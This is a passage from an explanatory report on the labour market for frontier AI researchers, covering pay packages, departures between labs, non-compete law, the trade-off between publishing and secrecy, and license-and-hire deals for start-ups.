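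Shengjia Zhao nearly left Meta too. *Meta taps four OpenAI researchers for Superintelligence team* (Gurman and Wagner, 2025) reported in June 2025 that Meta had recruited him and three other OpenAI researchers for its new Superintelligence team. According to a Financial Times report cited by The Decoder, he threatened to return to OpenAI and signed the paperwork. In July, Zuckerberg announced that Zhao was the team's chief scientist, and Zhao stayed.

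The most expensive known departure is Ruoming Pang's. Meta hired him from Apple, where he ran the AI models team, in July 2025 on a package reportedly worth more than $200 million over several years. About seven months later he moved to OpenAI, which had pursued him for months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI hires Meta AI researcher who previously led Apple's models team*. Part of his Meta package depended on reaching milestones, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple*. Leaving those milestones aside, if $200 million vested evenly over four years, he would have earned about $29 million and given up about $171 million. OpenAI may have replaced some of that, but nobody has reported what it paid.

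Andrew Tulloch announced in September 2026 that he was leaving Meta. He had refused the billion-dollar offer and later joined for an undisclosed sum, so his departure doesn't show that a billion dollars failed to keep someone. He waited until Meta had launched its new models and its Muse assistant, according to *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026), and gave no public reason for leaving.

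Meta's pay worked better than these cases suggest, because researchers who quietly stay for four years don't make the news. Meta also benefited from the people who left. Its models were competitive again by the autumn of 2026, 凤凰网科技 reported, and Tulloch stayed long enough to help with them. Seven months of Pang's work may even have been worth what Meta paid. But the largest offers look like an unreliable way to keep people for several years.

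### Founders who left their own company

A founder's stake is worth far more than an employee's grant if the company succeeds, and it gives the founder control over the research. These advantages did not keep the founders of Thinking Machines Lab together. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started the company in early 2025 and raised about $2 billion in its first round. Four of her co-founders had left by August 2026, and three of them soon changed jobs again.

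| Co-founder | Where they went first | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
| Andrew Tulloch | Meta, late 2025 | Announced his departure in September 2026 |
| Barret Zoph | OpenAI, January 2026 | Joined Google in August 2026 |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI, January 2026 | Joined Meta in August 2026 |
| Lilian Weng | OpenAI, July 2026 (reported) | |

*Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) describes Metz as the latest leading researcher to move between several rival labs. The company lost other early staff too. By April 2026, Meta had hired five of the company's founding members (a wider group than its co-founders), according to Invezz's *Inside the great AI talent war draining startups, powering Big Tech's ambitions* (2026).

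Weng is the only one of the four whose reasons are well documented. She said that being a co-founder was damaging her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, The Information reported that she was returning to OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. A founder has to raise money, recruit and manage, but at a large lab she can do research without those duties. Some people must be willing to give up a good deal of equity for that.

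### Google's losses in 2026

In June 2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic within a day of each other. Shazeer was one of the two Character.AI founders whom Google rehired in 2024 as part of its $2.7 billion deal. He became a co-leader of Google's Gemini models but stayed less than two years. Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Two of his AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him to Anthropic.

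Neither man's pay before or after the move is public. But five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that the recent departures were partly about money. Meta and Microsoft were offering a lot of cash, while OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares that were not yet publicly traded. The employees also cited low morale and frustration with Google's place in the AI race.

The work had also changed as DeepMind organised itself more tightly around Gemini. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab and then had to build products for Google. Thirteen of the AlphaFold 2 paper's 29 authors have left DeepMind. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other projects during the previous year. Tighter limits on publication may also have driven some researchers away.

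DeepMind had about 12 arrivals for each departure in the second quarter of 2023, and the ratio fell gradually to about two in the third quarter of 2026, according to Zeki's data. DeepMind was still growing, but three direct competitors hired most of the people who left in the year to August 2026. Anthropic hired a quarter of them, Meta 21% and OpenAI 14%, Nolan reports.

### What holds people besides money

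A raise does least to keep someone who already wants to leave. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta's self-inflicted resignation-wave* describes a senior engineer at Meta who was so keen to join Google that he would have accepted lower pay. Meta offered him extra equity to stay. He told Google the amount, Google outbid it, and he left. Meta offered similar grants, worth $400,000 to more than $1 million over three years, to many of the senior engineers who resigned around that time. The largest went to people with offers from Anthropic or OpenAI. These engineers were not necessarily AI researchers, but a retention grant for a researcher could likewise do nothing except raise the amount a rival has to pay.

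Top researchers say they also care about access to compute, influence over what a lab builds and the freedom to follow their own technical approach, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. These reasons are plausible because they affect whether a researcher's ideas ever work. A scientist who believes in an unfashionable method can't test it at scale unless her lab gives her the chips. Zhao's case suggests that influence can keep a researcher when money might not, though Meta may have improved his pay as well as his title.

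Colleagues can also keep a researcher from leaving, so one departure can lead to others. If she values working with five particular people and two of them move to another lab, her own job gets worse and she has friends at the other lab. Adler and Pritzel moved after Jumper did, which fits this pattern.

People most often credit Anthropic's mission for its success in keeping staff. The company presents itself as a lab that puts AI safety first, and several of its founders left OpenAI after disagreements about OpenAI's direction. In the summer of 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would not match Meta's offers because that would be unfair to equally talented engineers whom Meta had not approached. According to OODA Loop, he claimed that staff were staying anyway. Amodei has an interest in saying so, but the turnover data broadly support his claim.

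A year later, Amodei seemed less sure. Axios reported, citing one unnamed source, that he was concerned about new recruits coming for the money rather than the mission. 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) presents this as a quoted internal warning but gives no source of its own, so the claim remains an unconfirmed account from one person.

The concern is still plausible, because modest pay can filter out people who care less about a lab's mission. Suppose 100 good researchers would consider working at a lab, and 30 of them care a great deal about its mission. If the lab pays $700,000 and its rivals pay $1 million, mostly those 30 will apply. If it matches its rivals, all 100 will apply, and interviewers will have to work out who is sincere about the mission. 新智元 repeats an unverified online story about an applicant who deleted his posts supporting open-source software, practised arguing that it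 was a security risk, and got a job at $1 million a year. At Anthropic, the filter has probably stopped working because the company's equity has made its early staff so rich.

A sense of mission can also make people leave. 凤凰网科技 reported that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 because he feared that the company and its competitors were racing to build something they might not be able to control. Someone who had joined only for the money would have had less reason to leave.

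### Why it is hard to isolate the effect of pay

Comparing labs can make high pay look ineffective even when it keeps researchers from leaving. Meta made the largest offers and lost many people, but it paid so much partly because it was already struggling to attract and keep researchers. Suppose a lab with a weak model would lose 30% of its researchers a year at normal pay and cuts this to 20% by paying more, while a more successful lab loses only 10% at normal pay. The first lab would still lose researchers at twice the rate of the second, even though higher pay had prevented a third of its departures.

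The people Meta recruited from rivals also differed from the colleagues they left behind, because they had all just shown they would change employers for a better offer. They would probably have been more likely than those colleagues to move again, whatever Meta paid them.

Anthropic's example has the opposite problem. Its staff didn't necessarily give up much money by staying when it refused to match offers. Its valuation rose from about $60 billion in the spring of 2025 to $350 billion early in 2026, so a researcher who had $5 million of unvested shares at the start could have had more than $20 million by the end, without any raise. That gain may have kept her there as effectively as her belief in the mission. Employees who joined early are likely to have both the strongest commitment and the most valuable unvested equity, so we can't tell from their staying which mattered more.

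A better test would compare similar people at one lab whose pay differed by luck. When a private lab's valuation jumps, two researchers who joined a month apart can do the same work on the same team but hold equity worth very different amounts. If researchers with less equity are much more likely to leave over the next two years, pay is probably the reason. Only the labs have the records needed to make this comparison.

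The press cases show only that a $200 million package doesn't guarantee a researcher will stay for even a year, and that founders sometimes leave companies in which they own a large stake. But if OpenAI halved its packages while its rivals kept theirs, it would almost certainly lose researchers quickly.

### What the law allows in California

A non-compete clause is a promise not to work for a competitor, usually for a fixed time after leaving a job. California has refused to enforce such clauses against ordinary employees since 1872. The main exceptions apply to people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024, state law has also voided clauses that employees signed in other states. A researcher in San Francisco can therefore leave OpenAI and join Anthropic without a waiting period.

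She still can't take her employer's trade secrets. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to protect. It can include the fact that an experiment failed. Employers find it much easier to prove that someone copied files than that she remembered a result. Federal law also bars judges from blocking a new job merely because of what a person knows, and California's courts have rejected the argument that she would inevitably use what she knows.

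In August 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, and accused him of copying confidential files after selling about $7 million of xAI stock. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. The following month xAI sued OpenAI, alleging a campaign to obtain xAI's secrets by hiring its staff. In February 2026 the judge dismissed that complaint because it described the conduct of departing employees without showing wrongdoing by OpenAI, but allowed xAI to file a new version.

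Apple has also sued OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work. It alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates, according to Axios. Like xAI's claims, this is unproven. Such suits can make people more careful about what they copy or say in an interview, but they don't stop an honest researcher from changing jobs.

### Paid waiting periods in Britain and the failed US ban

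British courts enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than the employer reasonably needs to protect its business. Employers can also use garden leave, in which someone who has resigned stays on the payroll but does no work. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using six-month non-competes for some British staff and year-long ones for some senior researchers, and was paying people during that time.

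Keeping a researcher idle for a year might cost DeepMind $1 million, but it may be worth the money because much of what she knows about its experiments will be out of date by the end. The delay also makes her less attractive to a rival that needs help now, which weakens her bargaining position while she is still at DeepMind. DeepMind's 78% retention rate may partly reflect these clauses rather than contentment. Researchers on garden leave may also still be listed as employees on LinkedIn, so the retention counts can lag their decisions to leave by months.

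In April 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to ban nearly all non-competes, which it estimated bound about 30 million American workers. A federal judge in Texas struck down the rule that August, before it took effect, ruling that the agency had no authority to make it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025 and said it would challenge particular employers instead. The rule would have changed little for labs in California, but it would have mattered in states such as New York, where courts can still enforce reasonable non-competes.

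### What research on non-competes finds

The best studies of non-competes use changes in state law, which affect similar workers differently for reasons unrelated to their employers' success. Michigan began enforcing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old statute. In *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*, Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found that Michigan inventors became about 8% less likely to change employers than inventors in states that still didn't enforce non-competes. The effect was larger for inventors with narrow technical specialisms, which many frontier researchers also have.

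Hawaii banned noncompete clauses for technology workers in 2015. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) found that job changes then rose by 11% and the pay of new recruits by 4%. *Ties that Truly Bind* (Garmaise, 2011) found that stricter enforcement of the clauses made executives less likely to change jobs and lowered their pay.

However, workers may get something in return for signing a non-compete. Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2021) surveyed more than 11,000 people for *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force*. Those who learned of the clause before accepting a job had better pay and training than people without one, while those who learned of it afterwards did worse. This is a correlation, and employers that are open about their contracts may be better employers in general.

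An effect of 4% is far smaller than the gap between a frontier researcher's pay and an ordinary engineer's, so California's law can't explain much of that gap by itself. But these studies cover workers who seldom have several companies bidding for them at once. A frontier researcher's pay depends heavily on what the second-highest bidder would offer. If her contract made every other lab wait a year to hire her, they would offer less, and her own lab could pay her much less without losing her.

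## Why do researchers want to publish, and what do labs allow?

Researchers want to publish partly because a paper shows future employers their ability, even if the lab where they wrote it fails. Some scientists accept lower pay for the freedom to publish, but many of those going into industry would give it up without extra pay. Until about 2022, the big AI labs let their staff publish much of their work. They now keep most of the methods behind their best models secret. High pay probably compensates researchers for some of that secrecy, but this can explain only a small part of what they earn.

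### A paper as insurance

A researcher who has spent three years improving a lab's training methods in secret has little to show another employer. She may have saved the lab 2% of its compute, but a confidentiality agreement stops her from describing the experiments. Former colleagues can vouch for her, but that helps only if the new employer knows and trusts them. Anyone can read a paper with her name on it, and it still counts in her favour if the lab closes, a manager cancels the project or her shares become worthless.

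Papers are a hedge for a researcher, since they are worth most to her if her lab fails. For example, she might have offers from two start-ups that are equally likely to fail. Both offer $500,000 a year in cash for two years. The first forbids papers and adds $1 million a year in shares, while the second allows papers and adds $800,000. If her lab survives, the shares are worth those amounts and her career goes equally well with or without papers. If it fails, the shares are worth nothing and she needs another job. For the next three years, that job would pay $1 million a year if she has papers and $800,000 if she doesn't.

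The secret offer thus brings her $400,000 more if the lab survives and costs her $600,000 if it fails.

| Chance that the lab fails | Average gain in shares from secrecy | Average loss of later pay | Better offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $360,000 | $60,000 | Secrecy, by $300,000 |
| 25% | $300,000 | $150,000 | Secrecy, by $150,000 |
| 40% | $240,000 | $240,000 | Equal |
| 60% | $160,000 | $360,000 | Papers, by $200,000 |

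If the extra $400,000 came in cash, she would keep it even if the lab failed, and she would be better off not publishing up to a 67% chance of failure. Shares are a poor way to pay her for giving up papers because they lose their value if the lab fails, which is when she needs the papers. A cautious person would also want more pay than a calculation based on averages gives, since a second source of income matters most to someone who has just lost the first.

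Publishing matters less as a hedge at Anthropic or OpenAI today than at a new start-up, because both are much less likely to close and their staff have been able to sell some of their shares. But healthy companies also end projects. When DeepMind moved most of the AlphaFold authors to other work, they already had their names on one of the best-known papers in science.

Employers respond to published papers. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) follows about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper to ICLR, a leading AI conference, between 2017 and 2020. Because ICLR makes rejected submissions and referees' scores public, the study could compare accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores and careers. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology firms by about 3 percentage points after a year,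 and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the two years after that. Since the two groups' papers were about equally good, the difference probably comes from the acceptance itself.

The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, who have little else to show an employer. Acceptance made male students more likely to join the big firms and female students more likely to get a tenure-track university job. The six firms include Alphabet and Meta but not OpenAI or Anthropic, so the study is better evidence about how people enter the industry than about how they move between frontier labs. In China, employers set the pay of ordinary researchers already in the industry by their best-known papers and their experience on important projects, according to 华尔街见闻.

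### How much pay scientists give up to publish

Comparing the pay of scientists who may publish with the pay of those who may not is misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. For example, an able biologist might have offers of $100,000 from a secretive firm and $80,000 from an open one, while a weaker biologist has offers of $70,000 and $56,000. If the able one joins the open firm and the weaker one joins the secretive firm, freedom seems to come with an extra $10,000, even though each biologist's offer from the open firm was 20% lower.

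*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) controls for differences in ability between people by comparing several job offers made to the same person. Stern collected the offers that postdoctoral biologists had received, with the salary and scientific freedom of each. Offers with more scientific freedom paid less, by roughly 20% to 25% where the employer allowed publishing. The result held when he left out university jobs, but it disappeared when he compared different people instead of different offers to one person.

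His sample was small. Employers that allow papers also often give scientists other freedoms, such as choosing their own projects, so scientists may be accepting some of the lower pay in exchange for those freedoms rather than for permission to publish.

An average discount can also hide large differences between people. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some were very reluctant to give up publishing however much they were paid, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. This fits an earlier survey, *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010), in which PhD students who preferred industry cared less about academic science and more about salary and access to resources.

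How much extra pay researchers want for giving up publishing also depends on why they want to publish. For *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial jobs that differed only in their rules on publishing. Those who valued papers mainly as a way to get better jobs needed a smaller raise to give them up than those who wanted to advance science. That makes sense, because higher pay now can make up for lower pay later, but it is a poor substitute for contributing to knowledge. The motive also matters to employers, because a researcher who accepts low pay to build a public record may later use that record to demand a raise or leave.

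Sauermann and Roach (2011), in *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists*, found that the more able scientists expected higher pay than others whether or not they could publish, and also asked for more money to give up publishing. An employer that allows papers avoids this extra cost but still has to pay more for able scientists. An employer could save money by hiring only people who don't care about papers, but its staff would then probably be less able on average.

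### Does the discount apply to offers in the millions?

Nobody has repeated Stern's comparison for frontier AI researchers. A biologist who gives up a quarter of an $80,000 salary loses $20,000 a year, while an AI researcher who gives up a quarter of a $1.5 million package loses $375,000. It is far from obvious that the AI researcher values the freedom to publish nearly 20 times as much.

Wealth could increase how much pay a researcher would give up for the freedom to publish. Someone who already has $20 million of shares would hardly notice another $375,000, so she can choose the job she likes better. But the people who care most about publishing may have stayed in universities, and a famous researcher has less need to publish as a hedge because one more paper adds little to her reputation.

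The premium also depends on how easily a lab can find people who don't mind secrecy. If it needs 300 engineers and 1,000 good candidates don't care about publishing, it can ban papers without raising pay. But if it wants one of the few hundred people who have run a large training job, it has to pay whatever that person asks. Some frontier researchers probably give up pay in order to publish, most likely those who want to advance science for its own sake. However, a discount measured among biologists is a poor guide to how much pay they give up.

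### What a lab gains and loses from a paper

Researchers interviewed for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016) understood that companies allowed publishing partly to hire other researchers and to look cutting-edge. One worked for a company that paid its staff extra for papers. Another saw permission to publish as the "prize" for a start-up's success.

Ahmed, in *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, used 200 million job advertisements and 1.1 million publications to study how firms' publishing relates to their hiring. Firms that were recruiting harder published more AI papers, mainly in the fields where they wanted staff. They also chose to publish papers with less commercial value. A firm can therefore use publishing to attract researchers without giving away its most profitable ideas, but candidates who read the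 papers learn less about the work they would be doing.

Publishing also keeps staff in touch with outside science. Academics share unpublished results more readily with people who share theirs, and referees find mistakes that colleagues miss. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance* matched a survey of industrial scientists with their papers and patents. The scientists who cared most about intellectual challenge, independence and contributing to society produced more original and more influential patents. Writing papers with academics explained part of the extra influence but none of the extra originality.

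The best-known example of how publishing can hurt a lab is Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, which OpenAI and other rivals then used to build their language models. Google had patented some aspects of the technology, but nobody paid Google for them, as the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla points out in 许悦's *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* (2026), a Chinese science-news report. In the same article, Nur Ahmed contrasts AI with pharmaceuticals, where a patent protects a drug after its maker publishes the findings. An AI company usually gains little by disclosing a technical advance, because a rival can use the idea internally without outsiders noticing.

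Labs have reasons for secrecy besides profit. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) lists the risk that others will misuse the work or accidentally cause harm with it, and the damage this would do to a lab's reputation. Outsiders can't easily check such reasons, because a lab that mainly wanted to protect its methods could give the same ones.

Publishing also helps rivals find researchers to hire. 华尔街见闻 reports that good AI researchers rarely advertise themselves on job sites, so Chinese headhunters look for them in the author lists of leading conferences, among the contributors to public code and in technical posts on X. Some headhunters used AI to read the papers and write a flattering message to each author. The method spread so quickly that researchers began to ignore the messages, and the headhunters went back to meeting people at conferences and outside university gates.

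"Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the transformer, had eight authors. All of them eventually left Google, most to found companies. The paper can't have been the only reason, but it gave investors who wanted to back a transformer expert a list of eight names. A list of 941 contributors, like the one for Gemini Ultra, is much less useful to a recruiter, which protects the employer but makes publication a weaker hedge for everyone listed.

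### Fewer papers per researcher

Publishing had fallen behind the growth of industrial AI research well before ChatGPT. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) linked the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census records of their jobs and earnings. They counted everyone who worked outside a university as working in industry.

| Industry's share in the United States | Around 2000 | Around 2019 |
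|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 48% | 68% |
| AI papers | 27% | 32% |
| AI patents | 86% | 95% |

These shares imply that a researcher in industry wrote about 40% as many papers as one in a university at the start of the period, and about 22% as many at the end. The calculation is rough, but individual careers show the same pattern. Researchers who moved permanently from a university to industry wrote 65% fewer papers a year on average after the move and obtained several times as many patents. Miserocchi and colleagues, using different data, found that five years after joining a top firm, people published 57% less than those who had taken tenure-track jobs. The gap was smaller for AI papers, at about 46%.

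许悦 reports on a 2026 preprint by John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science works, and his team. They searched for papers from all 317 AI start-ups that had been worth more than $1 billion while still private between 1998 and 2025, and counted only papers in which a company employee had played a leading role. They found 2,077, of which 688 were preprints. More than half of the companies had no such papers, and together the companies produced about one in a thousand of the AI papers published in 2025.

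OpenAI's papers received nearly 40% of all citations in the study, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers. Many of the other employees are not researchers, and the count leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where OpenAI releases much of its work. The study also leaves out the labs inside Google and Meta, which are not start-ups. It shows how little AI start-ups publish in the scientific literature, but not how much they disclose in other ways.

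### What each lab allows

For a decade, big technology companies recruited academics with higher pay and a promise that they could keep publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. By early 2024, after ChatGPT started a race for customers, the leading AI companies were asking staff to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing.

Apple, which had been very secretive, moved in the opposite direction. Researchers interviewed in 2016 criticised it for not publishing, and many took its silence as a sign that its work on machine learning had not got far. That December, Apple's new head of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, told a conference audience that its staff could publish. Apple published a paper within weeks, and it won a prize at a leading computer-vision conference the next year. Apple has published AI research ever since, but Ruoming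 Pang still left for Meta in 2025.

Google and DeepMind, which merged their AI labs in 2023, were once among the most open companies in the field. The Washington Post reported that in February 2023 Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff to hold back papers until Google had turned the work into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported stricter rules at DeepMind. Researchers needed several approvals to publish, and "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, according to *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). It also became harder to publish work that might expose weaknesses in Google's products, according to the same article. "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now," one researcher said, in an extract on Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

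DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could still contribute to outside research. A six-month delay does little harm to a researcher who wants a paper on her record, unless someone else publishes the idea first. The delay helps DeepMind more than it hurts her, because a rival could go through a big training run without the idea before the paper comes out.

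Meta's FAIR lab, which LeCun founded in 2013, made open publication one of its main attractions. Meta released detailed papers on earlier Llama models but no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford (2025), which announced that year's scores in an index of how much AI developers disclose. Among the six companies included in every edition of the index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth. Google lost credit for publishing its Gemini 2.5 documentation late.

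OpenAI described the design of its earlier language models in papers. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, architecture and training data, citing competition and safety. The company still publishes research on selected subjects, including safety tests. But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of parameters, amount of data or length of training for several of their largest systems.

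Anthropic publishes a lot about safety and about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It said in 2023 that it generally does not publish work that would make AI more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up progress. This policy also suits its business. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) says interpretability is relatively unproblematic to publish, while some research on defending models against attack is safer to keep private because attackers could learn from it. An interpretability researcher at Anthropic can therefore build a public reputation, but a colleague in pre-training mostly can't.

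Several Chinese labs disclose more about how they train their models. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI have released model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) with technical reports that explain parts of the method and name the staff. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model used an asterisk to mark people who had left, and the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed version in 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba still scored in the bottom half of the transparency index, which also covers training data and the effects of a model's use, among other subjects. These labs had less compute than their American rivals and a greater need to attract customers and recruits, so they probably had less to lose by explaining their methods.

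Author lists on technical reports make job moves easy to follow. People in the industry told 36Kr that 程晔安, a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5, joined Moonshot in 2026 and is listed on the technical report for its Kimi K3 model. They said he worked mainly on post-training for coding agents, one of Zhipu's strengths.

### Researchers who left over limits

The best-known dispute over publication came in December 2020, when Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's AI ethics team, lost her job after Google asked her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its employees' names from it. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) calls this a dismissal and uses it to illustrate the risk that companies will discourage research that conflicts with their commercial interests. Google said it had accepted her resignation.

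Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for advanced AI, left in October 2024 and named limits on publishing as one of his reasons. He accepted that a company needs some limits but found it too hard to write about all the subjects that mattered to him. The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in 2025. Wired reported that he had warned colleagues about a tension between careful analysis and advocating for the company. OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research.

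All three wanted to write about the effects of the technology, not to publish a training method. Such writing may embarrass a company without revealing any trade secret. A raise is probably a poor way to settle this kind of dispute, because it doesn't help a person who wants the public to know about a risk achieve that aim.

LeCun's reasons for leaving Meta are less clear. In October 2025 The Information reported that Meta had added another review before FAIR could publish, and that LeCun had talked of resigning as the lab's chief scientist. He left Meta soon afterwards. But he had also argued for years that language models, in which Meta was investing heavily, would not lead to human-level intelligence, and his new company works on a different approach.

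The Financial Times reported that the stricter reviews at DeepMind had contributed to some departures. Zeki Data's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's hiring and retention had worsened as its publication rules tightened. The timing is weak evidence that the rules were responsible, because DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures had been falling since 2023, when the company also faced a merger, a push to build products and much richer rivals.

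Most people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. None of these companies offers much more freedom than DeepMind does to publish the methods behind its best models, so most of those people probably moved for other reasons. Some may have joined safety teams that publish more, and others started companies where they could set their own rules on publishing.

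### What can replace a paper

Labs release many documents that are not scientific papers. A system card, which comes out with a new model, describes what the model can do and how the lab tested it for dangers. It is useful to customers and outside safety researchers, but it usually contains little about training and gives a future employer little idea of what any one person did.

Peer review may take months or years, and many AI companies prefer to announce results on their own websites, as Avijit Ghosh of the AI platform Hugging Face explains in 许悦's article. If a blog post names its authors and contains enough detail for experts to judge the work, conference acceptance adds little for a researcher those experts already know. Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability research this way. The ICLR results suggest that unknown students still benefit from formal acceptance.

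Open weights are strong proof that a team can build a good model, because anyone can download and test it. Ghosh argues that where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results. But open weights, like a long author list, don't show what an individual researcher contributed, so she still needs someone to say which part was hers.

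Researchers may easily find someone to vouch for their work, because only a few hundred people can run a large training job and many of them have worked together. Each one who leaves for a rival lab becomes another possible referee there. Young researchers told 36Kr that taking part in the core training of a leading model was the best thing they could do for their careers, so a lab that publishes little can still attract them. In July 2026, The Information found young PhDs constantly queuing at OpenAI's booth at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

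Private reputation works badly for a researcher who has fallen out with her manager or whose best work was on a project few people saw. Relying on it can also expose the lab's secrets. According to 36Kr, job interviews are the most common source of technical leaks, with some candidates describing their team's methods to the competitor interviewing them. A researcher with good papers can talk about those, but someone without any may feel she has to reveal confidential work to prove she is good.

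### Does high pay compensate for secrecy?

OpenAI's history fits the idea that labs pay more when they restrict publishing. In its early years, the company promised openness and could not match its rivals' pay. It now publishes far less and pays far more. But over the same period it also gained a for-profit arm, valuable equity and much more compute, any of which could have raised its pay.

Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who left universities for industry earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia, while writing far fewer papers. The whole 63% shouldn't be treated as compensation for publishing less, because industry jobs also differ in workload, job security and access to compute, and the people who took them may already have cared little about papers.

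As a rough estimate, if secretive labs paid enough extra to offset the 25% discount Stern found for jobs that allow publishing, a quarter of their researchers' pay would be compensation for secrecy. For a package equal to Anthropic's average of $1.28 million, that is $320,000. The remaining $960,000 is still well above the $392,000 (in 2015 dollars) that the top 1% of AI academics earned in 2021. For one of Meta's largest reported packages, at $62.5 million a year, a quarter would be nearly $16 million. Hardly anyone can value publishing that highly, so the largest offers must have other causes.

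Several Chinese labs publish more than the American ones, and typical pay in China is much lower. This is also consistent with labs paying researchers extra to accept secrecy. But smaller compute budgets could explain the lower pay too, and the available figures don't show whether the Chinese labs that publish most pay less than those that publish little.

The labs could test whether secrecy raises pay by repeating Stern's comparison of job offers made to the same person. Some recruits have offers both from a team that publishes, such as interpretability at Anthropic, and from a pre-training team that doesn't. If the secretive teams regularly offered the same person more, secrecy would be one likely reason, though they might also pay more because pre-training skills are scarcer. A lab could rule out that second explanation by letting recruits to a single team choose between more pay and the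 right to publish.

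## How does competition for researchers change what labs do?

Competition for researchers affects how large firms take over start-ups, how labs divide their compute and who inside a lab may know its secrets. Since 2024, several large firms have hired a start-up's leaders and licensed its technology instead of buying the company, which usually avoids an automatic review by competition authorities. Labs also recruit by offering compute, small teams and personal attention from chief executives. Because labs depend on people who can easily leave, staff have some influence. They have used it to bring back a chief executive and to oppose military contracts, but there is little evidence that it can make a lab slow down.

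### How a license-and-hire deal works

In a license-and-hire deal, a large firm agrees with a start-up's founders to hire them and the staff it wants, and to pay the start-up a fee for the right to use its technology. The licence is usually non-exclusive, so the start-up still owns the technology and can license it to others. The start-up may also agree not to sue over the departures. It uses much of the fee to pay its investors, and the remaining staff carry on under a new chief executive.

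Microsoft did this in March 2024 with Inflection AI, a chatbot start-up. It hired the founders and 70 employees, and paid $620 million for the licence and $30 million for a promise not to sue, according to the American Action Forum, a US policy institute. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors.

Ordinary employees can get much less from such a deal than from a takeover. Suppose a large firm will spend $1 billion, and an engineer owns 0.1% of the start-up. In a takeover she would get about $1 million, if no investors had a prior claim. If the firm instead pays a $400 million licence fee and spends $600 million on pay packages for 30 recruits, she gets at most $400,000 unless she is one of the 30. Investors may take the whole fee, which would leave her with only her shares in a company that has lost its best researchers.

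OpenAI had planned to buy Windsurf, which makes software for writing code with AI, for about $3 billion. The deal collapsed in July 2025, and Google immediately hired Windsurf's two founders and about 40 of their colleagues. TechCrunch reported that half of the $2.4 billion Google paid went to investors and half to pay packages for the recruits. Many of the roughly 250 people left behind expected no payout, especially those who had joined within the past year. Three days later a competitor, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf and promised every employee a payout. It laid off 30 of them within weeks and offered the others money to leave.

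Staff at Character.AI did better. They and the company's investors reportedly sold their shares at a valuation of about $2.5 billion, two and a half times the previous year's.

| Deal | Reported payment | Who moved | What was left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | $650 million | The founders and 70 employees | A company selling AI to businesses |
| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | The founders and about 66% of staff | A small team with the original product |
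| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Two founders and about 30 of 130 staff | The chatbot business |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49% of the shares | The chief executive and a few colleagues | Nearly the whole company |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Two founders and about 40 staff | About 250 staff, later part of Cognition |

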